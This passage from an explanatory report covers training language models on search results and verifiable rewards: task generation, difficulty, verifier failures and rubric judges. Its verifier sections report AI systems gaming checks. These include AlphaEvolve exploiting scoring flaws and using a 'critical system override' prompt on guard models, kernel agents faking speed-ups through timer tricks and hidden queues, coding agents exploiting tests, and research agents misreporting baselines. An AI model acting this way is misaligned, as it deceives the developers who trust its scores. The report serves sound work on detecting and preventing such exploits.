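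Generating the tasks took more computation than learning from them. Hubert and colleagues estimate that one Google TPU chip would need about 100,000 days for the translation and about 80,000 for the main reinforcement learning phase.

During training, AlphaProof searches through possible proof steps, and its neural network learns from the steps of the proofs and disproofs found. This is close to what Novikov and colleagues proposed for AlphaEvolve, applied to a field with a huge supply of tasks. The final network solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with only 300 search simulations, a level that earlier versions could not reach even with far more search. This is good evidence that a network can absorb the results of search and apply them to new problems. But AlphaProof's 3-billion-parameter network only proves Lean statements, so we can't infer from this experiment how much a general-purpose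 model would gain.

For problems that remain unsolved, AlphaProof evolves new tasks. A language model writes simpler, more general or otherwise related versions of the original problem, then uses the promising ones to write more, for up to 15 rounds. This produces hundreds of thousands of variants per problem, and AlphaProof trains on them while continuing to attempt the original. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it proved three of the five non-geometry problems this way, taking two to three days for each.

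Training on variants raised the score on past Olympiad problems from 43.7% to 58.3%, but it used 1,000 times as much computation per problem (500 TPU-days instead of 12 TPU-hours). It gained about 5 points for each tenfold increase in computation, compared with about 4 for ordinary search. The main advantage of variants may be that they let the system use much more computation, rather than use it much more efficiently.

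### Programs that come with proofs

Formal Disco addresses a shortage of verified programs. In languages such as Dafny, a verifier can prove that a program meets its specification, but few people write such programs, and the largest public collection for Dafny contains fewer than 800 files. Formal Disco uses three model-based workers to produce more. The first writes a small program inspired by a random project description, the second repairs programs that the verifier rejects, and the third extends programs that pass.

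Each finished program can then provide training tasks. Poesia and colleagues remove the hints or the proof that the verifier relied on and train a model to restore them. They discard cases where the program passes verification without the removed part. The original program shows that a solution exists, and the verifier can also accept a different one. However, the verifier can't check whether the specification describes anything useful.

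Without the random project descriptions, the model kept returning to textbook exercises such as stacks and search trees. Its programs contained 151 different subject words, compared with 555 in an equal-sized sample generated with the descriptions, and the share of attempts that produced a verified program fell from 23.0% to 12.8%. *Absolute Zero* encourages variety by showing the model earlier tasks and asking for something different. Formal Disco's results suggest that this method may not be enough to maintain variety over a long run.

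With a single attempt, the open model trained on Formal Disco's data matched Claude Opus 4.5 at 43.0% on VerusBench, a set of programs in a version of Rust. The same model scored 40.9% after training on SAFE, an earlier dataset that adapts existing programs, so Formal Disco's data had only a small advantage on a first attempt. With 32 attempts, the gap widened to 59.1% versus about 51%. The model did worse at proving lemmas, where training raised its single-attempt success from 4.5% to 25.5%, compared with 61.6% for Claude Opus 4.5.

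### Environments for agents

An agent acts over many steps, using tools, files or a search engine, so its training tasks need an environment for it to act in. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) therefore defines a task as a problem, an environment and a verification system.

GitHub is a rich source of tasks because its records pair reported faults with the code changes that fixed them. DeepSeek mined millions of these pairs and used an agent to turn them into tens of thousands of working environments in at least eight programming languages, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) also describes inserting bugs into existing code and writing matching fault reports. The original code shows that each problem has a solution. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes reusing environments that have already passed their checks, for example by setting new tasks in them, injecting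 faults or making them harder. Agents can also create repair tasks by deliberately breaking command-line environments, as in CLI-Gym, which is cited in the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026).

Other environments are entirely artificial, including 1,827 that DeepSeek's agent built for general tool use. *SynthTools* (2025) reports 6,800 environments with 73,883 tools and 79,925 verifiable tasks. A language model simulates each tool, which avoids the cost and limits of real online services, and the pipeline discards tools that the model cannot simulate reliably. These totals are hard to compare because a simulated tool and a real software project offer very different amounts of practice.

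The more parts a task has, the more can go wrong with it. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek had several agents attempt each task. A separate agent then inspected the environment and the attempts for factual errors, mismatches between the instructions and the scoring, and ways to cheat. DeepSeek also turned failures its employees reported into new environments, so that the model could practise what it had done badly.

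The released models combine many kinds of training, so their overall scores can't show how much the environments contributed. *DR Tulu 2*, by Chen, Faria and colleagues, measures this more directly. They trained agents to answer research questions, either on the live web or in a simulation that used a local collection of documents and likely search results. A model generated the questions and verifiers from the documents. On the live web, average accuracy was 27.5% before training, 35.4% after live training and 38.2% after simulated training. The simulation also cut the cost of search from $4,548 to $17.52.

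### Choosing tasks of the right difficulty

A task can have a perfect verifier and still teach a model nothing, because GRPO needs a mixed group, with both correct and wrong answers. If each of n answers is correct with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n

For groups of 16, this gives:

| Success rate per answer | Chance of a mixed group | Average number of answers per mixed group |
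|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | about 1,000 |
| 1% | 15% | 108 |
| 5% | 56% | 29 |
| 10% | 81% | 20 |
| 50% | more than 99.99% | 16 |
| 90% | 81% | 20 |
| 99% | 15% | 108 |

A task that the model nearly always solves is as unproductive as one it almost never solves. The tasks that suit a model change as it improves, so a fixed collection loses value during training. An average success rate of 50% across the collection is not enough, because the model could always solve half the tasks and never solve the others, which would produce no mixed groups.

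Zhao and colleagues build difficulty into the reward for proposing a task. The model attempts each proposed task several times. The reward is zero if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, and otherwise equals the fraction of attempts that failed. With 16 independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the expected reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)^16, which is highest when p is about 17%. The proposer therefore learns to aim for tasks harder than those with a 50% success rate, where mixed results are most likely.

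AlphaProof similarly prioritises among existing problems, favouring new ones and those with mixed recent results over those it always or never solves. It also allows more search after failures, which can make a previously unsolved problem useful. EvoSyn's filter removed 25 problems, nearly all of them too simple. Qwen3-8B scored 24.8% on LiveCodeBench when trained without them and 24.4% with them, too small a difference to show that removing them mattered.

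Developers can also adjust a task's difficulty. *ProgAgent* (2026) describes building each task at four sizes, with the same tools but different amounts of data. From the smallest size to the largest, DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts fell from 95% to 42%. If all tasks of the same size were equally hard, its success rate per attempt would fall from 31% to 7%, and the share of 16-attempt groups containing both successes and failures would fall from nearly 100% to 66%. But when the model could write programs to call the tools, its chance of at least one success in eight attempts stayed above 87% at every size. Most of the added difficulty therefore probably came from making many repetitive calls, not from harder reasoning.

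Evolutionary code search has two advantages here. The first is its continuous score, which helps training as well as the search. If 1% of attempts at circle packing beat the record and the verifier checks only for that, all attempts score the same in about 85% of groups of 16, and those groups provide no training signal. If the verifier returns the sum of the radii instead, almost any group with two or more valid packings contains different scores, though the differences must still be larger than the noise.

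The second advantage is a better starting program. In the earlier example of a solution that requires six edits, each with a 5% chance of success, the model succeeds from the initial program about once in 64 million attempts. From a program that already contains four of the edits, it succeeds once in 400 attempts, and 4% of groups of 16 are mixed. With five edits in place, 56% are mixed. Formal Disco's workers show a similar pattern. Claude models succeeded in 11% to 23% of attempts to start a verified program, depending on the language, but in more than 40% of attempts to extend one. The comparison is slightly unfair because only programs that had already passed the verifier were available to extend.

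Every program in a search database can serve as a task in which a model is asked to improve the program and the existing verifier scores the result. A developer can choose starting programs to suit the model's current ability. This gives plenty of control over difficulty but adds little variety, because all the programs in one database address the same problem.

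## How verifiers go wrong and what that does to the data

Every training method described so far relies on the verifier's score. If a verifier passes a wrong solution, rejection sampling keeps it as an example for the model to imitate, and an evolutionary search may build on it for the rest of the run. The number of wrong solutions that pass depends on the type of verifier, the difficulty of the task and how strongly the search optimizes for the score.

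### What a passing result proves

The table lists the main types of verifier, roughly in order of how much they guarantee:

| Verifier | What a pass proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | the formal statement follows from the axioms | whether the statement means what its author intended |
| Exact check of a construction | this object meets the stated conditions | whether a better one exists, or whether the pattern continues |
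| Test suite | the program is right on the tested inputs | its behaviour on all other inputs |
| Simulation or timing | the program scored this well in this set-up | its performance anywhere else |
| Answer matching | the final answer agrees with the reference | whether the reasoning is sound and the reference is right |

A proof checker such as Lean can correctly accept a proof of something nobody meant to prove. In Lean, subtracting natural numbers never gives less than zero, so 0 − 1 equals 0. The statement "n − 1 + 1 = n for every natural number n" is true in ordinary arithmetic but false in Lean, because the left side is 1 when n is 0. A faulty translation of a problem into Lean may also contain contradictory assumptions, such as x > 2 and x < 1, which make any conclusion provable. AlphaProof's many mistranslated problems do little harm to a network that only proves Lean statements.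 They would do more harm if a developer trained a general-purpose model on their proofs paired with the original English problems.

An exact check of a construction verifies only the case checked. Georgiev and colleagues looked for sets of numbers with few distinct sums and few distinct products. For primes near one billion, AlphaEvolve's sets slightly beat the expected growth rate. The researchers concluded that this came from the sets' modest size and would not last as the numbers grew.

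Test suites have a similar gap. One of AlphaEvolve's tasks, from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, was to cover an n × n grid with as few rectangles as possible, leaving exactly one free square in each row and column. The prompt asked for a program that works for every n, but the verifier tested only values of n that are perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for all perfect squares, but the one that the researchers tested on other sizes gave inconsistent results. In EvoTrace, gains on the visible tests for ordinary programming problems often failed to carry over to the hidden tests.

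Answer matching ignores how the model reached its answer. A model could simplify 16/64 by crossing out both sixes and still get the correct answer, 1/4. Lucky guesses also pass. A blind guess succeeds half the time on a yes-or-no question but only once in a thousand on AIME, where the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

Matchers can also reject correct answers, for example when the reference is 1/2 and the model writes 0.5 or "one half". Suppose two answers in a GRPO group of four are correct and the matcher rejects one of them because of its format. The rejected answer's advantage is then −0.58 instead of +1.00, so training pushes the model away from a correct answer.

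### How many accepted solutions are correct

Let p be the share of candidates that are correct. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of correct candidates that pass, and let FPR, the false positive rate, be the share of wrong candidates that pass. Correct candidates that pass make up p · TPR of the total, and wrong ones that pass make up (1 − p) · FPR. The share of accepted candidates that are correct is therefore

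p · TPR / (p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR)

If 2% of 100,000 candidates are correct, a verifier with a true positive rate of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.01 accepts 1,900 correct and 980 wrong candidates, so 66% of the accepted data is correct. If only 0.1% are correct, a verifier with the same error rates accepts 95 correct and 999 wrong candidates, and the share falls to 9%.

| Correct candidates (p) | FPR 1% | FPR 0.1% | FPR 0.01% |
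|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.0% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 10% | 91.3% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| 2% | 66.0% | 95.1% | 99.5% |
| 0.1% | 8.7% | 48.7% | 90.5% |

Accepting more of the correct candidates would hardly help. In the hardest case, raising the true positive rate from 95% to 100% increases the share of accepted candidates that are correct from 8.7% to only 9.1%. Reaching 90% would require lowering the false positive rate to about 1 in 10,000.

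False positives are a serious problem for learning from search, whose main attraction is that it finds solutions a model rarely produces. The verifier has to be most reliable on the tasks where those solutions are rare. Suppose 0.1% of a model's answers are correct and the verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers. In GRPO with groups of 16, about 1.5% of groups then contain a correct answer that passes, while 15% contain a wrong answer that passes. Most of the groups that provide a signal therefore reward an error. The reward is also strong, because a lone accepted answer among 16 has an advantage of 3.87, the highest possible for a pass-or-fail reward at that group size.

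### How a search finds a flaw and spreads it

The formula assumes a fixed false positive rate, measured on ordinary wrong answers. A search raises the real rate because it keeps whatever scores well, including programs that do so only because of a flaw in the verifier.

Suppose each new program has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering such a flaw. Among 33,000 independent attempts, about three would do so, and a developer could easily overlook or remove them. An evolutionary search of the same length has a 96% chance of triggering the flaw at least once. If the program that triggers it gets the top score, that program becomes a parent, its children inherit the code responsible, and much of the remaining run may descend from it. The edit that introduced this code also looks like the biggest improvement of the run, so a filter that selects improving edits for training would include it.

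*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a three-month study of 11 mathematicians and more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments, describes reward hacking as a frequent failure. In one case, a program defined a new type of list and redefined its length. The verifier's code was protected, but the program could still pass it an object that gave false information. In ThetaEvolve, each program saves its solution to a separate file, which is then read by an evaluator whose own file cannot be changed. If the solution file can hold only plain numbers, this should also block the list trick.

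On the first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried, the verifier estimated an integral numerically, and AlphaEvolve could propose any function. It always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited the approximation to get an impossibly high score. On related problems, the researchers allowed only functions made of flat steps of equal width, which led to new records.

A subtler error appeared in a problem that asked how few triangles a network can have for a given density of connections. AlphaEvolve supplied 100 networks, each of which gave one point on a graph of triangle density against connection density. The verifier joined the points with straight lines and measured the area below them, with smaller areas scoring better. But parts of the true minimum curve bulge upwards, so a straight line between two points on it can pass below the curve, through combinations of densities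 that no network can have. AlphaEvolve placed its points where the lines cut off as much area as possible, and its score beat the proven optimum.

The researchers noticed that the result was wrong because they already knew the optimum. On an open problem, the same result would have looked like a discovery. They replaced the straight lines with bounds that follow from a proven inequality, and the search then converged on the correct curve.

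A verifier that rejects good solutions can also push a search towards exploits. In one experiment, programs had to question three guards, some of whom might lie, and choose the door with the largest prize. Cheap language models played the guards. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that should have won $110 every time, but the guards often misunderstood them, so the average was only $83. Later programs included a claim that a "critical system override" required the guards to answer truthfully, and won $110 every time without having to solve the logic puzzle.

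In a similar game, AlphaEvolve had to identify a hidden function by questioning another cheap model, and it found phrasings that made the model reveal the function. Limiting the model's answers to "yes" and "no" prevented this, but many of the answers were still wrong.

### Wrong formulas and rounded numbers

Sometimes the error is in the verifier's formula. In the third autocorrelation inequality, the function's convolution with itself can be negative, so the score should use its largest absolute value. AlphaEvolve's verifier instead took the absolute value of the maximum, which ignores deep negative dips. For example, if the convolution rises to 1.4 and falls to −3, the correct score is 3, but the faulty formula gives 1.4.

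The published record of 1.4557 came from this formula. *ThetaEvolve* describes the error as one of several typos and reports that the function behind that record scores much worse under the correct formula, as does the one behind the earlier record of 1.4581. After a public exchange about the mismatch in November 2025, Georgiev and colleagues' paper now lists two separate problems. AlphaEvolve improved the bound from 1.4993 to 1.4688 on the original problem and from 1.4581 to 1.4557 on the one that the faulty formula measures.

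After the correction, ThetaEvolve's best score of 1.4930 should be compared with 1.4688 rather than 1.4557, which narrows the gap. A training example that paired the original problem with AlphaEvolve's 1.4557 function would have been wrong, even though the search had worked as programmed.

Circle packing shows how much a small tolerance can matter. AlphaEvolve's verifier allows no overlap, ShinkaEvolve's allows 10⁻⁷ and OpenEvolve's allows 10⁻⁶. ThetaEvolve uses OpenEvolve's rule, then shrinks the circles slightly to obtain a strictly valid packing. Taking 10⁻⁶ off each of the 26 radii is enough, and lowers the sum of the radii by 0.000026. That is well below ThetaEvolve's lead of about 0.00012 over AlphaEvolve, but about a hundred times its lead of 0.00000025 over ShinkaEvolve. A difference that small is meaningful only if both packings have passed the same strict check.

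Verifiers use tolerances because computers usually round numbers. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly larger than 0.3. A verifier that requires exact equality would reject correct solutions, and one that allows a margin accepts some that are slightly wrong. Exact arithmetic with fractions avoids both errors but takes longer. For one problem, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast floating-point verifier, which they call leaky, with a slower one that used fractions. For another, which counts how often points lie exactly on lines, they allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes. This made the check reliable but excluded some arrangements.

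A verifier can also be designed to underestimate scores slightly so that it can't accept a false record. In a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, AlphaEvolve looked for the largest solid that fits through a corridor with two bends. Standard geometry software accumulated errors over thousands of steps, so the researchers divided the solid into small cells and counted only those that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. This gave a guaranteed volume of at least 1.81, compared with an estimate of 1.84.

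### Programs that only look faster

Verifiers that measure speed are especially easy to fool because the program runs on the same machine as the clock. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which combines evolutionary search with language models to write kernels for graphics processors. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), Sakana reported kernels 10 to 100 times faster than those in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. An outside user then found that some of the kernels were bogus.

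Sakana conceded the point within days. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), an article on the technology site Hackster, quotes the company as saying that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes a common trick of this type: the kernel does nothing, and the verifier reads the result from reused memory, which may still hold the correct answer from an earlier calculation.

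Similar exploits appear when developers train models on kernel tasks. In early training runs for *CUDA-L1* (2025), 82 of 250 generated kernels (32.8%) moved work to an extra queue that the timer did not wait for, which produced a false 18-fold overall speed-up. The developers changed the timer so that it waits for every queue. Users on GitHub later found another exploit, in which the program returned an object that would calculate the result only when it was needed. The verifier now checks that the output is an ordinary block of numbers already in memory.

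If a developer had used those 250 kernels as training data, a third of the examples would have taught the timing trick. Choosing only the fastest kernels would probably have raised that share.

In *Kevin* (2025), another project that trains a model to write kernels, the model sometimes copied the PyTorch reference, which earns the reward for a correct answer with no speed-up. It also wrapped faulty kernels in code that switches to the reference when the kernel fails, so the example looks like a working kernel. The developers gave zero reward to programs containing certain words, including `try`, `except` and `pass`. Such rules take little compute and are effective against known tricks, but they also reject legitimate programs that use these common Python words.

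*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) gives the most detailed count. Checks during execution and a language model that inspects the code together flagged 589 submissions by AI agents, 14.5% of the total:

| Exploit | Submissions | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | 259 | calculates with less accurate numbers, then converts the result back |
| Altered timer | 134 | replaces the function that measures time |
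| Hidden queue | 100 | moves work to a queue that the timer ignores |
| Stored output | 67 | saves the answer during the correctness check and replays it during timing |
| Other | 29 | uses extra threads, for example, or is correct only once |

This figure shows that a correctness test and a timer alone would have let many exploits into the data. It is not the verifier's false positive rate, because the total includes correct submissions and nobody knows how many exploits both checks missed.

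Agents have even more opportunities to game a verifier, since they can run code and change files. NIST, the US standards institute, considers tests of agents particularly difficult to protect against gaming. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both exploited the tests openly. Some earlier benchmarks provoked such behaviour with contradictory tasks that could not be solved without cheating. The forum post *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that leading models also exploit the evaluation on realistic tasks if the tasks are hard enough.

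### What false rewards teach a model

A verifier that makes many random errors can still provide a useful training signal. Suppose it flips each result with a probability of 40%. Correct answers then pass 60% of the time and wrong ones 40%, so correct answers still earn 0.2 more on average, a fifth of the difference with a perfect verifier. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, flipped rewards at random and found that a Qwen model still learned mathematics nearly as well as with clean rewards.

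That result may not hold for other models. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues gave Qwen's mathematics models random rewards and still saw large gains on a standard test, while Llama and OLMo models gained little. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so training must have strengthened useful habits that the Qwen models already had. An experiment on Qwen alone therefore can't show how much noise training tolerates in general.

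Unlike a random error, an exploit passes the verifier every time. Fully optimizing the RLVR objective, v − β · KL, multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(v/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With a pass-or-fail verifier, every accepted answer gets the same factor, whether it is correct or not, so the ratio of correct to wrong answers among those that pass doesn't change.

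In the hardest case above (p = 0.1%, FPR = 1%, β = 0.1), the ideal solution passes the verifier more than 99% of the time, but only about 9% of its answers are correct, up from the original 0.1%. A developer who looked only at the verifier's results would believe the model had solved the task.

Real training can be worse than this for two reasons. First, with a continuous score, an exploit may score higher than any legitimate solution. If it scores 0.4 more, its probability grows by an extra factor of e^(0.4/0.1), or about 55. Second, exploits carry over easily between tasks. Each kernel needs its own improvements, but replacing the timer works for all of them, so training on many kernel tasks repeatedly reinforces the same exploit.

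Flawed verifiers can affect a model's behavior beyond the tasks they check. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which a model learned to exploit flawed programming tasks during reinforcement learning. The model also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage work in unrelated situations. Telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable in that setting largely prevented this wider change, but did not stop the exploits. One plausible explanation is that a model that learns to cheat against instructions also learns something about what kind of assistant it is.

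Search traces could carry this risk into fine-tuning. During the guard puzzle, the model behind AlphaEvolve wrote that it would attack "the framework of the simulation itself" instead of following the puzzle's rules. A training example that included this reasoning and the successful edit would teach the exploit and an argument for using it. Developers who train on reasoning should therefore remove the whole lineage of an exploit, not only the final program.

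### Hidden tests and second opinions

One remedy is to keep some of the tests out of the search. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose agents can run their own experiments but can't see the cases that determine the official score. In one task, packing items into bins, the agents know how the 100 test sequences are generated but can't see the sequences themselves. The system also withholds anything a program prints and the details of most error messages, since a program could use these to pass information about the hidden cases to the agent.

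After the search, Peng and colleagues tested the programs on new cases not used in it. AgenticEvolve produced better programs on average than OpenEvolve on both the hidden and the new cases, with all three language models they tried. This is good evidence that the gains did not come merely from fitting the hidden cases, although the new cases mostly came from the same distributions. They also acknowledge that their programs ran without an operating-system sandbox.

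A hidden test becomes less useful if the search keeps using its score, because the search retains programs that happen to do well on that test. The search must therefore never use the final test's score. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* applies this separation to thousands of optimisation runs. The agents see an easily computed proxy for success, while the researchers also score the programs on real tasks. A widening gap between the two scores would suggest that the search has started to exploit the proxy.

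A language model can also check the verifier for known exploits before a search begins. AlphaEvolve's interface includes such a model, called a critique agent, which looks for weaknesses seen in earlier experiments. Bäuerle and colleagues found it effective against common exploits, but new ones still emerged during the runs. The mathematicians often started with a short run, looked for suspicious results, repaired the verifier and started again.

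Checking the solutions that pass with a second verifier can greatly improve the data if the second verifier makes different mistakes. Suppose two verifiers each have a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1%, and their errors are independent. A correct candidate then passes both 90.25% of the time, and a wrong one passes both 0.01% of the time. If 0.1% of candidates are correct, the share of correct solutions in the accepted data rises from 9% with one verifier to 90% with two. If half of the wrong solutions that pass the first verifier also pass the second, the share is only 15%. Running the same tests twice would remove some timing noise but would not expose an exploit that works every time.

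Georgiev and colleagues combined several kinds of checks in their work on Kakeya sets, sets of points in a finite space that contain a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found new constructions in three dimensions, and Deep Think, a Gemini reasoning system, derived formulas for their size, with proofs. The researchers compared the formulas with the actual sizes for several primes, and in one case AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions, the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof and there was no exact formula to compare, so the researchers checked the proof by hand.

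Such checks are too slow to run on every candidate in a search, but they only need to run on those that the first verifier accepts. In the hardest example, 1,094 of 100,000 candidates pass, so the second check could take about 90 times as long per candidate as the first and only double the total verification time.

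## Reasoning tasks that have no reliable verifier

All the remedies for faulty verifiers apply only where somebody can write a verifier, and nobody knows how to write one for much of the reasoning that people do at work. Developers can either train a model on mathematics and code and hope that the skill carries over, or have a language model do the grading.

### What makes a task hard to check

Sometimes experts don't agree on what a good answer is. NeurIPS, a major AI conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The second figure follows from the first if each committee accepts 25% of the papers, because each then accepts 12.5%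 that the other rejects, which is half of the papers it accepts. A model trained to satisfy one such committee would learn that committee's tastes along with whatever makes a paper good.

Other tasks have a clear criterion for success but are slow to test. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need manual experiments from AlphaEvolve's scope, because the search depends on automatic scores. Drug development is an extreme case because clinical trials take years, as *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) points out. Testing many candidates at once would help only a little, because the steps of an evolutionary search must happen in sequence. If each of the 15 mutations behind AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication program had needed a three-year trial, the sequence would have taken 45 years.

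The effects of a decision may also appear only after people start to rely on it. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) gives the example of a tool for predicting sepsis made by Epic, a health-records company. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own validation but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. A proxy for the later effect sometimes works. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, using a simulator based on records of past workloads as its verifier. Measurements after deployment confirmed the simulator's results, and the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average.

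Finally, the value of some work lies in choosing the question. A verifier for circle packing can rank two packings, but its score doesn't measure whether packing circles is worth doing. Kirgis and colleagues argue that AI research involves many such choices, including which hypotheses to consider, what evidence would settle them and when to start over. These choices have no score, so an agent can't improve at them by making small changes and keeping the ones that score better.

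### Does training on mathematics carry over?

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained the base model Qwen3-14B on the same mathematics questions in two ways. One version imitated correct answers from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which the researchers selected by rejection sampling. The other learned through GRPO, with a reward for a correct final answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on some of their tests:

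| Test | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
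| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning improved all nine scores, while imitation lowered six of them. Some of these changes probably have little to do with reasoning. HaluEval questions take a yes or no answer, so blind guessing should score about 50%, and a score of 2.3% most likely means that the model stopped answering in the expected form. The planning score may have jumped because the base model presented its answers in the wrong form and training corrected this. A third version, which imitated answers written without a reasoning trace, gained only three points on AIME but still reached 69.3% on planning.

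Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 open reasoning models and found the same pattern across sizes and model families. Their summary measure divides a model's average relative gain in other fields by its average relative gain in mathematics, so a large rise from a low starting point can outweigh all the other results. The third version scores +741.5 for other kinds of reasoning, although it got worse at programming and medicine.

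They attribute the difference between the methods to drift. Reinforcement learning changed the model's token probabilities much less than imitation did, and the changes mostly affected words that structure an argument, such as "but" and "so". The imitated answers came from another model, though, so the experiment can't separate the effect of supervised fine-tuning from the effect of copying another model's style. Either explanation is a concern for distilling search results, because a model fine-tuned on AlphaEvolve's programs would also be imitating, and might lose other skills unless the developer mixed in other data.

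In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) looked at transfer in more directions. They built Guru, a set of 92,000 verifiable examples from six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, tables and simulation (predicting what a program does without running it). They then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 examples from one domain at a time.

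Models improved at mathematics, code and science even when trained on examples from other domains, but they improved little at logic, simulation and table tasks without examples of those tasks. Cheng and colleagues suspect that pretraining had already covered the first three domains so well that almost any further training improved performance. Even in those domains, training on other domains helped most on the easier tests and much less on AIME and LiveCodeBench.

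Training on harder questions worsened transfer to some tasks. When the researchers kept mainly the difficult mathematics questions, the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME score rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on HumanEval, a set of simple programming exercises, fell from 82.3% to 73.1%. Its scores on harder programming problems hardly changed. This complicates learning from search, because the problems that need a search are hard by definition.

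A mixture of all six domains generally matched or beat training on the target domain alone, though it contained six times as many examples. Trained on the full dataset, the 7-billion-parameter Guru model scored 39.4 on a type of logic puzzle included in its training, while a model trained mainly on mathematics scored 1.0. IFEval and LiveBench are better tests of whether the training generalizes, because they fall outside the six domains. The small Guru model scored 35.8 and 18.6 on them, slightly below the 39.6 and 19.8 of a model trained mostly on science and mathematics. The larger Guru model led both of its rivals on both tests, but by only 0.2 points on IFEval. Covering more domains clearly improved performance in those domains, but the evidence that it helped elsewhere is weak.

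Every test in these two studies has a reference answer or an automatic check. Lee and colleagues found transfer between optimisation problems, but those also have reference answers or automatic checks. So none of this work measures whether practice in mathematics improves a legal argument or a research plan. Testing that would require human graders or a reliable verifier, which these tasks don't have.

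### Turning a rubric into a reward

The other approach is to replace the verifier with a language model that grades answers, known as a judge. Asking it for a single mark out of ten leaves a lot to its taste, so developers often give it a rubric, a list of specific criteria with weights. The judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

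R = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and cᵢ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Suppose a patient on blood thinners asks about taking ibuprofen. The rubric gives 5 points for warning about bleeding, 3 for suggesting a safer option and 2 for plain language. Four sampled answers might score as follows:

| Answer | Warns about bleeding | Suggests a safer option | Plain language | Reward | GRPO advantage |
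|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | 1.0 | +1.37 |
| B | yes | no | yes | 0.7 | +0.34 |
| C | no | yes | yes | 0.5 | −0.34 |
| D | no | no | yes | 0.2 | −1.37 |

From here on, training works as it does with any other verifier. The graded reward, like the sum of the radii in circle packing, can give different scores to answers that all fall short of the goal.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the method by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, using rubrics written by other language models. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, the trained model scored up to about 30% higher in relative terms than one trained on a single overall mark without a rubric. The best variant used one overall mark from a judge that saw the whole rubric, instead of adding up marks for each item. HealthBench also uses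 rubrics and a language model as judge, so some of the gain may come from learning to write answers that satisfy a checklist.

Cheng and colleagues used a judge more narrowly, having a model with 1.5 billion parameters decide whether an answer to one of Guru's science questions means the same as the reference. They considered this noisier than their other verifiers, so they kept only questions that a strong model solved far more often than a weak one. Difficulty filtering left 3,600 of 31,700 science questions, or 11%, compared with 46% of the mathematics questions.

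Partial credit can reward flawed research. *Into the Unknown* (2026) describes a test in which nine agents worked on 15 open research problems, each with a detailed rubric. When a submission had to meet every criterion, nearly all the scores were zero. This is unsurprising, because an agent that meets each of 20 independent criteria 90% of the time meets all of them only 12% of the time. Counting criteria separately did distinguish the agents, and even the weakest met 44% to 53% of those specific to the research direction. A developer training on such tasks would get almost no signal from the strict score, but the lenient one would reward papers that no scientist should accept. Six of the nine agents failed at least one research-integrity criterion in every submission, and some submissions misreported baseline results or contained hard-coded ones.

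### How training exploits a judge

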